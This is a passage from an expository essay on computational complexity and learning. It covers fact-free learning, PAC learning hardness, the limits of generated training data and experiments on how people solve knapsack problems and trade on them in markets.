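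The answer matters for a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann, which implies that Bayesians who start with the same prior and have common knowledge of each other's current beliefs cannot disagree. Honest people often do disagree, and the 2018 paper suggests this might be because the computations needed to reach agreement in a network are intractable. The proof concerns very rare signals, so it only weakly supports this explanation of everyday disagreement. It does show that people who exchange opinions for long enough may still be unable to work out what those opinions imply.

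## Data whose pattern is hard to find, and learning from solved examples

The investor could make her own examples by running a program, but agents more often learn from past cases. Three amounts then matter, and they can be very different: the number of cases needed to determine the answer, the computation needed to extract the answer from them, and the computation that was needed to produce them. A database may already contain enough data to determine which variables best predict economic growth even though nobody has time to find them, and a single solved example may spare an agent a computation that it could never have finished.

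### Learning without new facts

*Fact-Free Learning* (Aragones, Gilboa and colleagues, 2005) gives an example that assumes Russia counts as a democracy. Ann thinks that Russia might start a war against a Western country. Bob asks her to name a war between two democracies. She suggests the War of 1812 between England and the United States, and Bob asks her to leave out colonial wars. She can't think of another and concludes that Russia may not be so dangerous, although Bob has given her no new facts about any war.

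They model Ann's memory as a table with a row for each past case and a column for each attribute. She wants a few columns that together predict another column well. The measure of accuracy is R², the share of the variation in the predicted variable that the best linear formula accounts for, so an R² of 1 is a perfect fit. Her problem is then a yes-or-no question:

Given variables X₁, …, X_m, a variable Y, a whole number k and a number r, can at most k of the X variables predict Y with an R² of at least r?

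Checking a set of variables takes one regression, but finding a good set may mean trying a great many. There are 658,008 ways to choose 5 variables out of 40. A person who checked one set a minute without a break would need 15 months. A computer that ran ten million regressions per second would finish in under a tenth of a second, but it would need more than 22 years to try every set of 13 variables out of 100.

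Aragones and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, meaning both NP-hard and in NP, for every target r above 0. Their proof turns another NP-complete problem, exact cover, into a regression. An exact cover is a choice of subsets that together contain every element exactly once. For example, suppose the elements are 1, 2 and 3 and the available subsets are {1, 2}, {3} and {2, 3}. The first two form an exact cover. Each subset gets two variables, X and Z:

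| Row | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | Z₁ | Z₂ | Z₃ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Element 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Element 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Element 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Subset {1, 2} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Subset {3} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Subset {2, 3} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a formula with at most three variables fits every row. To fit the last three rows, it needs at least one variable from each X–Z pair, so it has exactly one from each, each with a coefficient of 1. Using X₁ means choosing the first subset, and using Z₁ means leaving it out. In an element's row, the formula's value is the number of chosen subsets that contain that element, which must equal 1. A perfect fit therefore exists exactly when an exact cover does. In this example, the formula is Y = X₁ + X₂ + Z₃.

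As it stands, the constant 1 would also fit every row. To prevent this, the proof adds a copy of each row with the signs reversed, so that every variable averages 0 and a constant does not improve the fit. For targets below 1, it also adds a row in which Y equals some number M and everything else is 0, along with a reversed copy. No formula can explain these two rows. In the example, with M = 2.44, a perfect fit to the other rows gives an R² of 0.502, while three variables that fall short of a perfect fit reach at most 0.497. Deciding whether three variables can reach an R² of 0.5 therefore decides whether there is an exact cover.

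If k is fixed at 5, the number of sets grows only as the fifth power of the number of variables, so the problem in the theorem is hard only when k can grow too. The pattern Ann missed involves just the two countries' types of government, and Aragones and colleagues say she missed it because it had not occurred to her to sort wars that way. Her case therefore illustrates learning without facts, but not computationally hard learning. Aragones and colleagues also leave open whether a fast method could find a set of variables that is nearly as good as the best.

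Their further claim, that NP-complete problems tend to be hard on average under any reasonable distribution of inputs, is too strong. According to *Hard Instances on Demand* (2026), many natural random distributions produce systematically easy instances. The paper therefore uses an optimizer to search directly for inputs on which a solver runs for a long time.

### Why Ann is not updating on an observation

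The database determines the R² of every set of variables, just as two factors determine their product. A logically omniscient Ann would already be certain whether a given set's R² reaches 0.9, and no question from Bob could change her mind. Aragones and colleagues also conclude that in a Bayesian model with perfect rationality, people change their opinions only when they receive new information.

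Bob's question could itself be new information, as a defender of the model might reply. People usually ask such questions when they know the answer, so Ann could take the question as evidence that wars between democracies are rare. In the example, however, she goes through the wars she remembers and finds only one between democracies. She would have reached the same result if she had drawn the question from a hat.

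Another approach treats the result of the search as if it were an observation. Ann starts with some probability p that the pattern holds in her own database, searches her memory, and updates on what she finds. Aragones and colleagues call such models "pseudo-Bayesian" and consider them compatible with their own. As with the repaired knapsack agent, the drawback is that Ann must give positive probability to claims that her own data contradict. These models also don't explain which patterns she is likely to miss, whereas the theorem does so at least partly.

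Honest people can also disagree because of learning without new facts. Two people with the same data may notice different patterns, or notice the same ones but differ in how much accuracy they would give up for a simpler rule. Someone who improves a rule by swapping one variable at a time can get stuck, so two people who start from different variables may settle on different rules even after a long search. A short message suggesting a set of variables can often end this kind of disagreement. The other person can check the set with one regression, although the regression cannot show that no better set exists.

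### How many examples fix a rule

A pattern in the data may also be a coincidence. Suppose Ann has 20 cases and 40 variables, all independent, normally distributed noise, and wants to predict another column of noise. A given set of five variables has only about a 0.017% chance of reaching an R² of 0.8. But there are 658,008 such sets, so on average about 110 of them will reach it, though none would predict a new case.

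The theory of PAC learning, whose idea Liu's guarantee for selectors adapts, studies how to find rules that do work on new cases. Its starting point was Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, which asks what a learner can acquire from examples in a polynomial number of steps. In the usual form of the definition, an unknown rule from a known class labels each case "yes" or "no". The class is PAC learnable if one algorithm meets these conditions for every rule in the class, every probability distribution over cases, and every ε and δ above 0:

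- The algorithm sees only labelled cases, drawn independently from the distribution.
- With probability at least 1 − δ, it outputs a rule that mislabels at most a fraction ε of new cases from the same distribution.
- Its running time is polynomial in the size of the unknown rule, 1/ε and 1/δ.

Without the condition on time, a simple calculation shows how many examples are enough. A rule that mislabels more than a fraction ε of cases agrees with m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). If the class contains H rules, the chance that any such rule agrees with all the examples is less than H × e^(−εm). This is at most δ when

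m ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many examples, the learner can safely choose any rule in the class that fits them all. The required number grows only with the logarithm of H, so a modest number can be enough for a very large class, but the learner still has to find a rule that fits.

### A rule that is hard to find in one form and easy in another

Suppose a lender approves people who have a job and savings, or own a house and have no debts, or have a guarantor. This rule is a three-term disjunctive formula. Each term is a list of conditions, and a case gets a "yes" if it meets every condition in at least one term. An observer who knows 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant wants to learn the rule from past decisions. A term can include each fact, include its negation, or leave it out, so there are at most 3^20 terms and 27^20 formulas. With ε and δ both at 5%, about 1,400 past decisions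 are enough to determine a formula that is at least 95% accurate.

Pitt and Valiant (1988) proved in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* that finding such a formula can be hard, by turning colouring problems into learning problems. For three terms, the argument can use the problem of colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbours match. The "map" may be any network of neighbours. Each country i becomes a variable xᵢ. The learner sees a "yes" example for each country, in which only that country's variable is false, and a "no" example for each pair of neighbours, in which only those two variables are false.

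Take four countries in which every pair are neighbours except 2 and 4. Colour 1 red, 3 green, and both 2 and 4 blue. The term for each colour lists every country that does not have that colour:

(x₂ and x₃ and x₄) or (x₁ and x₃) or (x₁ and x₂ and x₄).

When only x₂ is false, the blue term, x₁ and x₃, is still true, so the formula correctly gives "yes". When x₁ and x₂ are both false, every term is false, because each colour's term includes at least one of these neighbours. If 2 and 4 were also neighbours, there would be a "no" example in which only x₂ and x₄ were false, and the blue term would wrongly accept it. In general, a three-term formula fits all the examples exactly when the map has a three-colouring. If the permitted error were small enough, a learner would have to fit every example, so it could solve the colouring problem. Pitt and Valiant conclude that, unless RP = NP, no polynomial-time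 algorithm can learn three-term formulas when its output must also be a three-term formula.

The difficulty disappears if the learner may state the rule differently. The lender's rule is equivalent to four conditions that must all hold:

- a job, a house or a guarantor
- a job, no debts or a guarantor
- savings, a house or a guarantor
- savings, no debts or a guarantor.

Each condition takes one item from each of the three terms, and any three-term formula converts in the same way. With 20 facts, only 9,920 possible conditions mention up to three of them. The learner lists them all, crosses out every condition that some approved applicant fails, and approves anyone who meets all the rest. It never crosses out a condition that belongs to the true rule, so it never approves anyone the lender would reject.

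The larger class contains up to 2^9,920 rules, so for the same guarantee the formula for m gives about 138,000 examples instead of 1,400. That many examples are sufficient, though fewer may be enough. With about a hundred times as much data, an observer who only wants to predict the lender's decisions can use the larger class and avoid a search that may be intractable. An observer who has to state the three terms still faces the colouring problem. *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* makes the general point that a class may be hard to learn when the rule must be stated in one form, but may still be easy to learn when another form is allowed.

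### Extra examples in place of computation

For some rules, the learner needs extra data whatever form its answer takes. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) build a class of such rules from satisfiability. Each rule has its own logical formula with n variables. A case consists of a formula and a position i. If the formula in the case is the rule's formula, the label is bit i of a coded version of its first satisfying assignment, or of a string of zeros if it has none. For any other formula, the label is 0. The code has some redundancy, so most of its bits are enough to recover the whole assignment.

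One example with the label 1 reveals the formula, and the formula fixes every other label. An agent with unlimited time could therefore stop there and find the satisfying assignment by brute force. An agent with limited time can instead collect a number of examples proportional to n, read off most of the coded assignment, and decode the rest. (If examples with the right formula almost never come up, always answering 0 is accurate enough.)

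Blanc and colleagues prove that, unless RP = NP, no polynomial-time learner can succeed with a fixed number of examples. Suppose such a learner needed only ten. Someone could then solve satisfiability by taking any formula, writing down ten cases that contain it, and running the learner on all 2^10 = 1,024 ways of labelling them. If the formula has a satisfying assignment, the learner's answer to the correct labelling will reveal one, which is easy to check. The same method would work for any other fixed number. If satisfiability takes exponential time even for randomized algorithms, the number of examples must grow in proportion to n.

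Earlier researchers found similar trade-offs, but relied on assumptions from cryptography or about average-case difficulty. Blanc and colleagues present theirs as the first to rest on NP-hardness. A logically omniscient Bayesian agent that had identified the formula would gain nothing from another example, because it could already predict the label with certainty. But for a bounded agent that can't solve the formula, each further example supplies part of an answer it could not work out.

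### Building knapsacks around a known answer

An agent might hope to learn how to solve knapsack problems from a large collection of solved examples. If it creates those examples by solving each problem with an exact method, it uses the computation it hoped to save. Choosing a solution first and then constructing a problem that has that solution takes less computation.

Suppose a generator takes the list of ten items and sets the limit to 150, exactly the combined weight of items 1, 2 and 3. These have the highest values per unit of weight and fill the knapsack completely, so they must be the best set. The generator can produce millions of solved problems like this, with new items each time. A learner trained on them would soon learn to pack items in order of value per unit of weight, which solves them all. It would score 100% on new problems from the same generator, but on the original list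 with a limit of 265, it would reach a total value of only 322 out of a possible 375.

A less obvious generator produces questions about whether any set of items within a weight limit is worth at least a target value. To make the answer "yes", it picks a random set and uses that set's weight as the limit and its value as the target. To make the answer "no", it sets the target above the bound that comes from allowing one item to be cut, since no set within the limit can exceed that bound. A learner can score 100% on these questions by computing the bound and answering "yes" whenever the target does not exceed it. On the ten-item instance with a limit of 265, the bound is 380.8, so the learner would wrongly answer "yes" for every whole-number target from 376 to 380.

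*It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020) proves that every generator that runs in polynomial time and always attaches the correct label has such a gap, assuming NP ≠ coNP. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short, checkable proofs. For knapsacks, the assumption is the common belief that no kind of short proof can always confirm that a target is out of reach.

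The proof uses the generator's random bits. Suppose a generator outputs a problem with the label "no". Anyone who has the bits it used can run it again and confirm that it produces this problem and label. The generator attaches only correct labels, so the bits are a short proof that the answer is "no". The same is true of "yes" labels, so every problem the generator can produce has a short proof of its answer. If the generator could produce every knapsack question, every "no" would have such a proof, which contradicts the assumption. So it must miss some questions, and answering those it does produce is not NP-hard.

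A problem that is not NP-hard can still be hard. For example, a generator can multiply two 200-digit primes and present the product as a problem, with the primes as the solution. A learner given only the product may have no practical way to factor it. Yehuda and colleagues accept that the generated problems need not be trivial. They also construct an artificial NP-hard problem for which the answers to any efficient generator's examples are easy to guess, because the first bit almost always matches the answer once the examples are long enough. They suspect that many ordinary NP-hard problems have a milder form of this defect, but have not proved it. The theorem also does not show how many questions a generator misses, or whether those questions matter in practice.

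The part of the problem that a generator leaves out may still matter in practice. Yehuda and colleagues found this when they trained neural networks on an NP-complete database problem, deciding whether the results of one query always include the results of another. They labelled a small set of query pairs with a theorem prover, then made 99 variants of each pair by rewriting it in ways that could not change the label. After 15 million examples, the networks averaged 94.2% accuracy on new pairs made in the same way. Accuracy fell when the researchers tested them on all 537 million pairs of one small size, even though always answering "no" would have scored above 90% on those pairs. It was lower still on a balanced set of queries taken from the original random process without rewriting. Those queries were at the top of the size range, which may explain part of the drop.

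A simpler argument shows that generated examples can't give an agent a fast way to solve every knapsack problem. If the agent could both generate the examples and learn from them quickly, the two steps together would be a fast randomized algorithm for an NP-hard problem. Yehuda and colleagues add that the agent may not notice the failure, because a test set from the same generator has the same gaps as the training set.

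Generated examples can still be useful. *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction* (2026) describes a method for building satisfiability problems with certified answers and a structure that matches an existing benchmark. The method produces data orders of magnitude faster than solving each problem, and improves the neural networks trained on that data. If the generator runs in polynomial time, the theorem applies to it too, but a learner that only has to handle problems like those in the benchmark may not need the problems the generator leaves out. An agent could also learn from a small number of problems solved by an exact method, or use a learning method that needs no labels. Yehuda and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

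### Examples from outside

Solved examples can help an agent more when their labels come from a source that can compute what the agent cannot. Suppose a lottery publishes a new list of items and a weight limit every year, and the lists keep getting longer. Each list has exactly one best knapsack. If item 1 belongs in it, the even-numbered tickets win, and otherwise the odd-numbered ones do. A ticket holder who can't solve the knapsack can't tell from the list whether she has won. But if she sees one winning ticket, she can tell whether any other ticket from that year won.

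Huang, Broughton and colleagues (2020), in *Power of data in quantum machine learning*, use a construction of this kind to prove that labelled examples can let a fast algorithm solve problems it otherwise couldn't. They define a class of problems called BPP/samp, in which a learner gets a polynomial number of examples and must answer each new question correctly with probability at least two thirds. An efficient program draws the inputs for the examples, and the correct labels are supplied however hard they are to compute. In their proof, one bit that is impossible to compute decides, for each input length, whether the answers to an easy question are reversed. One labelled example reveals the bit, and the learner can then compute the answers for that length itself.

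They also give a more natural example from physics. A quantum system starts in a state that p numbers describe, evolves for a while, and then gives an average reading f(x). If an ordinary computer could quickly calculate the reading for every such system, it could quickly solve every problem that a quantum computer can, which most researchers doubt. But for any one system the reading has a simple form:

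f(x) = Σ B_kl x_k x_l,

where the sum runs over all pairs of the p numbers. (For complex numbers, the first factor is the conjugate.) The coefficients B_kl are hard to calculate from a description of the system, but a learner can estimate them from measured readings.

With two real numbers whose squares add up to 1, three exact readings are enough. Suppose the reading is 0.2 at (1, 0), −0.4 at (0, 1), and 0.5 when both numbers equal 1/√2. The first two readings are the coefficients of x₁² and x₂². The third is half the sum of all the coefficients, so the coefficient of x₁x₂ must be 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.2. For the starting state (0.6, 0.8), the learner can then predict a reading of

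0.2 × 0.36 − 0.4 × 0.64 + 1.2 × 0.48 = 0.392

without simulating the system at all.

In general there are p² coefficients, and Huang and colleagues show that a number of examples proportional to p²/ε² reduces the average error to ε. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many examples. This works well when p is small, but describing an arbitrary state of 30 quantum bits takes 2^30 numbers, about a billion, so p² is about 10^18. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their example needs an amount of data comparable to the size of the model.

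The readings are useful because the physical system has carried out a computation that the learner can't. Huang and colleagues point out that if an ordinary computer could efficiently reproduce everything in nature, data from nature would not help it efficiently solve more problems. The agent could then generate the data itself, as the investor did. In practice, an outside source may also be an ordinary computer that has had more time, so an agent with only an hour can benefit from a table that took a year to compute.

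Learning from examples has limits even when the learner is given correct labels. Huang and colleagues showed that any problem in BPP/samp is also in P/poly, the class of problems that a fast algorithm can solve with the help of an advice string. The string can contain anything, provided its length is polynomial and it is the same for all inputs of a given length. Huang and colleagues left open whether examples could be as useful as the best possible advice. Pérez-Guijarro (2024), in *On classical advice, sampling advice and complexity assumptions for learning separations*, proves that they can't be, unless the input distribution can be chosen freely. In that case, the frequencies of the inputs can encode the advice, and the learner can read it without looking at the labels.

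For knapsacks, the more important limit is an older result by Richard Karp and Richard Lipton. It implies that P/poly does not contain all of NP unless the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that extends above NP, collapses to a finite number of levels, which theorists consider unlikely. If they are right, no polynomial-size collection of solved knapsacks, from any source, can let a fast learner solve every knapsack. PAC learning, however, allows the learner to be wrong about a fraction of inputs, and *Exponential separations between classical and quantum learners* (2023) uses a separate class, HeurBPP/samp, for learners that may make such errors. Karp and Lipton's result applies only to solving every knapsack, so solved examples might still help an agent with most of the knapsacks it meets.

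## People solving knapsack problems for money

People have no fast method that solves every knapsack problem, but they do solve some. Murawski and Bossaerts paid 20 people to attempt eight knapsack problems. The participants did far better than random sampling. They rarely found the best set on the hardest problems, yet the sets they submitted were worth 97.4% of the optimum on average. These results are strong evidence that people do not always choose the best option, but much weaker evidence that they do not search in a Bayesian way.

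### The experiment

The participants were 18 to 30 years old and came from the general population. Each instance had 10 to 12 items. A computer screen showed each item as a square labelled with its value and weight, and participants clicked a square to pack or remove the item. The computer added up the total value and weight and rejected sets over the limit. It did not calculate value per unit of weight or keep a list of earlier sets, so participants had to calculate the ratios and remember the sets themselves.

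Participants had two attempts at each instance, for 320 attempts in all. Each attempt had a four-minute limit, though Bossaerts and colleagues later gave the limit as five minutes. Few participants needed the full time, and the average attempt took 172 seconds.

Participants earned between $0 and $4 per attempt, in proportion to the value of the set they submitted. If the payment was strictly proportional, the best set earned $4.00 and the average submission about $3.90. Filling the knapsack at random would have reached 85.3% of the optimum on average and earned about $3.41. Participants therefore had the same goal as the hiker, to pack as much value as possible, and lost only about 10 cents if they narrowly missed the best set.

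Participants found the best set of items in 37.4% of attempts. Murawski and Bossaerts compared this with random sampling. Participants tried about 14 different sets on average, and a randomly filled knapsack had a 0.7% chance of being the best one. Fourteen random draws would succeed about 10% of the time, so participants did nearly four times as well.

Murawski and Bossaerts say that the instances had 1,381 filled knapsacks on average, which must be a mistake. No filled knapsack can contain another, so an instance with 12 items can have at most 924 of them. The 1,381 probably counts every set that fits, full or not. The 0.7% is more plausible, since one of the eight instances, the one with the limit of 265, has 82 filled knapsacks, which gives a chance of 1.2%.

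### Sahni-k as a measure of difficulty

The success rate ranged from 2.7% to 74.4% across instances. To explain the differences, Murawski and Bossaerts used Sahni's approximation scheme, which starts from each possible set of k items, fills the remaining capacity greedily, and keeps the best result. An instance's difficulty level, called Sahni-k, is the smallest k for which this result is optimal.

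At level 0, greedy packing alone finds the best set. Meloso and colleagues print one such instance in full, with ten items and a weight limit of 1,500. Greedy packing selects seven items that weigh 1,398 and are worth 328. The other three weigh at least 530 each, and making room for any of them would remove more value than it adds. The hiker's three-item problem is at level 1. Greedy packing starts with A and reaches a value of 9. If the scheme starts with B instead, A no longer fits, so greedy packing adds C and the total value is 13.

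According to Bossaerts and colleagues, about 77% of participants solved the instances at level 0 and only about 7% solved those at level 4. The 77% is slightly too high to be an average over attempts, because no instance had a success rate above 74.4%. But the decline is not in doubt, because Meloso and colleagues had found it earlier with the same instances and 124 participants.

Greedy packing is a useful baseline because, by definition, it solves every instance at level 0 and none at higher levels. People did worse than greedy packing on the level 0 instances, which are the easiest, and better on all the others.

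Sahni-k is a rougher measure than its definition suggests. An instance's level depends on what the greedy algorithm does when the next item doesn't fit. If the algorithm stops instead of skipping to a lighter item, the hiker's problem moves from level 1 to level 2. The published levels also differ. Meloso and colleagues plot the eight instances at levels up to 6, while Bossaerts and colleagues place the hardest at level 4.

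The level is the number of items someone must get right before greedy packing can complete the solution. It does not measure the least work needed to solve an instance. The instance with the limit of 265 needs k = 3, so the scheme may have to fill up as many as 176 starting sets, although listing all the filled knapsacks takes only 82 evaluations.

Participants also did worse when there were more items, when more sets of items fitted in the knapsack, and when values and weights were closely correlated, which makes the items' ratios of value to weight hard to tell apart. Eight instances are too few to separate these effects, and Murawski and Bossaerts acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of Sahni-k from that of the correlation. They found that success was not significantly related to the size of the problem as represented in dynamic programming, which fits their expectation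 that people would not use a method that needs so much memory.

### How participants searched

Participants tended to pack greedily in the first few steps, choosing the items with the highest value per unit of weight. Later they took items out and tried others. Participants who exchanged several items at once did relatively better on instances with a high Sahni-k, where changing one item at a time cannot easily turn the greedy set into the best one.

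Murawski and Bossaerts compare this second phase to branch-and-bound, but the resemblance is loose. Branch-and-bound saves work by proving that whole groups of sets can't beat the best one found so far. We can't tell from the record of clicks whether anyone reasoned that way, because swapping items until no swap seemed to help would leave much the same record.

Participants also tended to keep their early choices. Murawski and Bossaerts measured how long each removed item had been in the knapsack, on a scale from 0 (just added) to 1 (there for the whole attempt). The wrong items that participants removed averaged 0.29, and participants seldom removed wrong items they had packed early. People whose first full knapsack was far from the solution tended to submit a set that was also far from it. Murawski and Bossaerts suggest that participants forgot why they had packed an item and assumed there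 had been a good reason.

Different people searched different parts of the problem. The average participant visited 3.6% of the possible sets, but the 20 participants together visited 42.1%. On every instance, at least one person found the solution quickly.

Among participants who found the best set on their first attempt, 31.2% failed to submit it on their second. Murawski and Bossaerts infer that most did not know they had solved the problem. Some may have forgotten the set, and asking participants how confident they were would have been a more direct test. Still, the inference is plausible because the screen showed the value of each set but not whether a better one existed.

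### Difficulty without an algorithm

Sahni-k measures how badly one particular method does. Another approach starts from the instance itself and is easiest to explain with the yes-or-no version of the knapsack problem, which sets a target value.

For the ten items with the limit of 265, the best value is 375. If the target is 300, the answer is clearly "yes", since even greedy packing reaches 322. If the target is 450, the answer is clearly "no", since even cutting an item could raise the total only to 380.8. A target of 376 is much harder, because the best value falls short of it by only 1.

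Something similar happens with randomly generated instances. Almost all have the answer "yes" when the limit is generous relative to the target and "no" when it is tight. This change, which computer scientists call a phase transition by analogy with water freezing, happens within a narrow range. Many kinds of algorithm take longest, on average, on instances in that range.

*Phase transition in the knapsack problem* (2018) describes the range for knapsacks with two ratios: the weight limit divided by the total weight of the items, and the target divided by their total value. For the target of 376, these are 265/597 = 0.444 and 376/836 = 0.450. The paper also uses data from people looking for the best knapsack, treating each set of items they tried as a point with its own two ratios. It reports initial evidence that people, like a standard solver, spent more time near the transition.

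*Computational cognitive requirements of random decision problems*, by Yadav, Bossaerts and Murawski, reports a better test, in which each participant answered yes-or-no questions about one of three problems: knapsack, travelling salesperson or satisfiability. The knapsack part also appeared separately as *Generic properties of a computational task predict human effort and performance* (2021). In the travelling salesperson problem, 23 people had to decide whether a route of at most a given length could connect all the cities on a map. In the satisfiability problem, 24 people had to decide whether some setting of switches would turn on every light bulb, which is a visual way of asking whether a logical formula can be true.

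| Problem | Size of each instance | Instances per person | Time limit | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | 6 items | 72 | 25 seconds | 83% |
| Travelling salesperson | 20 cities | 72 | 40 seconds | 85% |
| Satisfiability | 5 variables | 64 | 110 seconds | 87% |

The odds of a correct answer near the transition were about four times lower for knapsacks, eight times lower for routes and five times lower for formulas. Participants also spent more time on these instances in the route and formula problems, where they could answer early. The knapsack task could not test this because everyone had to wait the full 25 seconds.

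The transition describes random instances on average. For a single knapsack question, the researchers measured the gap between the target and the best achievable value, divided by the total value of all items. If the best achievable value is 375 and the items total 836, a target of 376 gives 1/836, or about 0.001, while targets of 300 and 450 both give 75/836, or about 0.09. People made more mistakes when the gap was smaller. The gap accounted for 47% of the variation in accuracy between knapsack instances and 74% between route instances, but only 17% between formulas.

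Participants also took longer over near misses in the route problem. The researchers point out that someone who only tried routes at random would find nothing whenever the answer was "no", and so would take about as long over a near miss as over a clear "no". They infer that people rule out groups of possibilities without trying each one. The longer times are better evidence for something like branch-and-bound than the clicks in the earlier experiment, though participants could produce the same pattern by roughly estimating the length of the shortest route.

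Unlike Sahni-k, these measures do not assume that people use a particular method. But calculating the gap requires knowing the optimum, so a participant cannot use either measure to predict how hard an instance will be. The participant can instead use the instance's position relative to the transition, which depends only on the numbers in the question.

### Trading on the best knapsack

Participants working alone tried different sets and could not tell whose was right. A market might let them share what they had learned. Meloso and colleagues tested this in 2009 by letting participants trade $1 securities on the items, as in the ten-item example. Each participant began with cash and five shares of every security, and the market stayed open for 14 minutes. Participants also wrote down the set they thought was best, but earned nothing for getting it right.

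The researchers compared the market with a prize modelled on the patent system. The first person to find the solution earned $66, which was also the average total payout of the securities. Participants had seven minutes. When someone won, the researchers announced it but kept the solution secret.

In the market, 27% of participants reported the best set, compared with 17% under the prize system. The abstract of the published paper by Meloso and colleagues concludes that the market "performed better than the patent system". However, the prize system gave participants half as much time, and once the experimenters announced a winner, nobody else could earn any money. When the researchers doubled the time and announced the winner only at the end, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The experiment shows that a market can do about as well as a prize, but it is weak evidence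 that a market does better.

Securities on items in the best knapsack traded at higher prices on average than the others. Anyone who had worked out part of the solution could profit by buying some securities and selling others. Why anyone agreed to trade with them is less obvious, since an offer to buy suggests that the buyer knows the item is in the solution. Meloso and colleagues think overconfidence may explain it. Nobody could be sure of having the solution, so each trader could believe they were closer to it than the person they were trading with.

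In later experiments, the prices revealed little. In their asset-pricing paper, Bossaerts and colleagues gave everyone the same list of items and a program for trying out sets, then opened a market in 10 or 12 securities. They report that prices behaved as if a single agent were drawing knapsacks at random. The average trader's solution was better than the one prices implied, and traders who were closer to the solution earned more. Prices became less accurate as Sahni-k rose, but not as the number of filled knapsacks rose.

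Bossaerts and colleagues had predicted poor prices on theoretical grounds. They argue that market prices cannot offer a sure profit for long, so prices must change as if a Bayesian were setting them. Such a Bayesian, they say, learns slowly about knapsacks. The weak point in this argument is that whether a profit is sure depends on what traders have already worked out.

The ten-item instance with the limit of 265 illustrates this. Suppose that all ten securities trade at 50 cents and that a trader can sell as many shares as she likes. For each item, she sells one share per unit of weight, so she sells 21 shares for item 1, 97 for item 2, and so on. The 597 shares bring in $298.50. She must later pay $1 for each share on an item in the best knapsack, which comes to at most $265 because the knapsack can weigh at most 265. She makes at least $33.50 without knowing which set is best.

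She can also buy shares in proportion to the items' values, 836 in all. Once she knows the greedy set, she knows the best set is worth at least 322, so these shares will pay at least $322. Buying them gives a sure profit if the common price is below 38.5 cents, and selling shares by weight gives one if the price is above 44.4 cents. Neither strategy guarantees a profit at a common price between these two figures. When she finds the set worth 372, the first figure rises to 44.5 cents, so at least one of the strategies guarantees a profit at any common price.

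Each discovery therefore narrows the range of prices that offer no sure profit, and a trader who has solved the problem can profit from any price other than $1 or $0. Requiring that prices offer no sure profit only rules out prices that some trader has already done enough computation to exploit and has enough money and shares to trade against. It doesn't force the market to learn by random sampling. Traders in the experiments had limited money and shares.

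Trading helped individuals even when prices were poor. Bossaerts and colleagues found that participants improved their sets of items by reacting to heavy trading in low-priced securities. A burst of buying in a cheap security may have drawn attention to an item most people had dismissed.

Whether markets help people solve knapsack problems also depends on their design. *Resource allocation, computational complexity, and market design* reports three further experiments. Markets with a full set of securities produced noisy prices and spread knowledge poorly. Prices were accurate and knowledge spread well when each instance had a single, carefully chosen security. A security on every item therefore seems to help a little at best, while a more selective market can help a lot if its designer knows which security to choose.

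Computational difficulty may even help some markets work. In *How computational complexity can restore general equilibrium in markets with indivisible goods*, Bossaerts, Ioannidis and colleagues consider buyers with tight budgets and goods that come only in whole units. If everyone with the same tastes wants the same bundle, such a market may have no prices at which supply equals demand. In their model, prices make it hard to work out the best bundle a buyer can afford. Buyers with the same tastes then put in different amounts of effort and choose different bundles, which can bring demand into line with supply.

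### Effort and the comparison with ambiguity

Participants in the 2016 experiment worked longer on harder instances. Murawski suggested when the study came out that people "could somehow sense" how difficult a problem was, as quoted in the University of Melbourne's *Computer 'brains' solving mysteries of human behaviour*. This was puzzling because nobody can calculate Sahni-k without already knowing the solution. The University of Melbourne's *Neural correlates of instance complexity* describes a later project that used brain scans to look for signs that people detect difficulty.

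*Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty* (Bossaerts, 2026) reviews two decades of research and concludes that people do not appear to decide in advance how much effort to put into a hard problem. Neural signals early in the task do not correlate with the measures of difficulty that researchers can calculate beforehand.

People can work longer on harder problems without predicting how hard they will be. Suppose someone packs greedily, then exchanges items until several exchanges in a row bring no improvement. They soon stop on an easy instance, where the greedy packing is already the best set, but continue longer on a hard one because they keep finding small improvements.

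Participants also spent most of their time searching after the average gain per step had fallen to zero, which happened early on. Murawski and Bossaerts regard this as a violation of the economic principle that people work until the gain from a little more effort equals its cost. They infer that time had some cost for participants, who rarely used all four minutes. That cost may have been very small, however, since participants were not allowed to do anything else during the task. Whether any model of optimal effort fits this behaviour is a question for the theory of costly computation.

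More surprisingly, participants came closer to the optimal value on the instances that fewer of them solved. The correlation was 0.84, though across only eight instances. This may be because some instances have many sets that are almost as good as the best, so a good set is easy to find even when the best one is hard to find. However, the University of Melbourne's *Approximation complexity and human decision-making* summarises a study that varied how hard it was to find a nearly optimal solution, and in that study people made worse decisions as this got harder.

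Decision theorists have traditionally classed uncertainty about hard problems as ambiguity, meaning uncertainty to which a person can't assign definite probabilities. In the standard example, one urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls and another holds an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins, which is called ambiguity aversion. Someone with the same aversion to computational uncertainty would avoid hard knapsack problems.

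Bossaerts concludes that people neither simply avoid hard problems in this way nor treat them as rational decision theory prescribes. Participants in the 2016 experiment spent more time on difficult instances, which fits this conclusion. However, the experiment did not directly test for ambiguity aversion, which is a preference between options, because it did not offer participants an easier problem or a sure payment instead. A direct test would have to let people choose between a bet on a knapsack problem and a bet on a coin toss.

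In the University of Cambridge's *Uncertainty because of complexity*, Bossaerts's laboratory proposes that people facing this kind of uncertainty try to control surprise instead of maximizing reward. The knapsack results described here don't require that explanation, since most of them can be explained by people swapping items to find a better set.

### Whether failure rules out a Bayesian search

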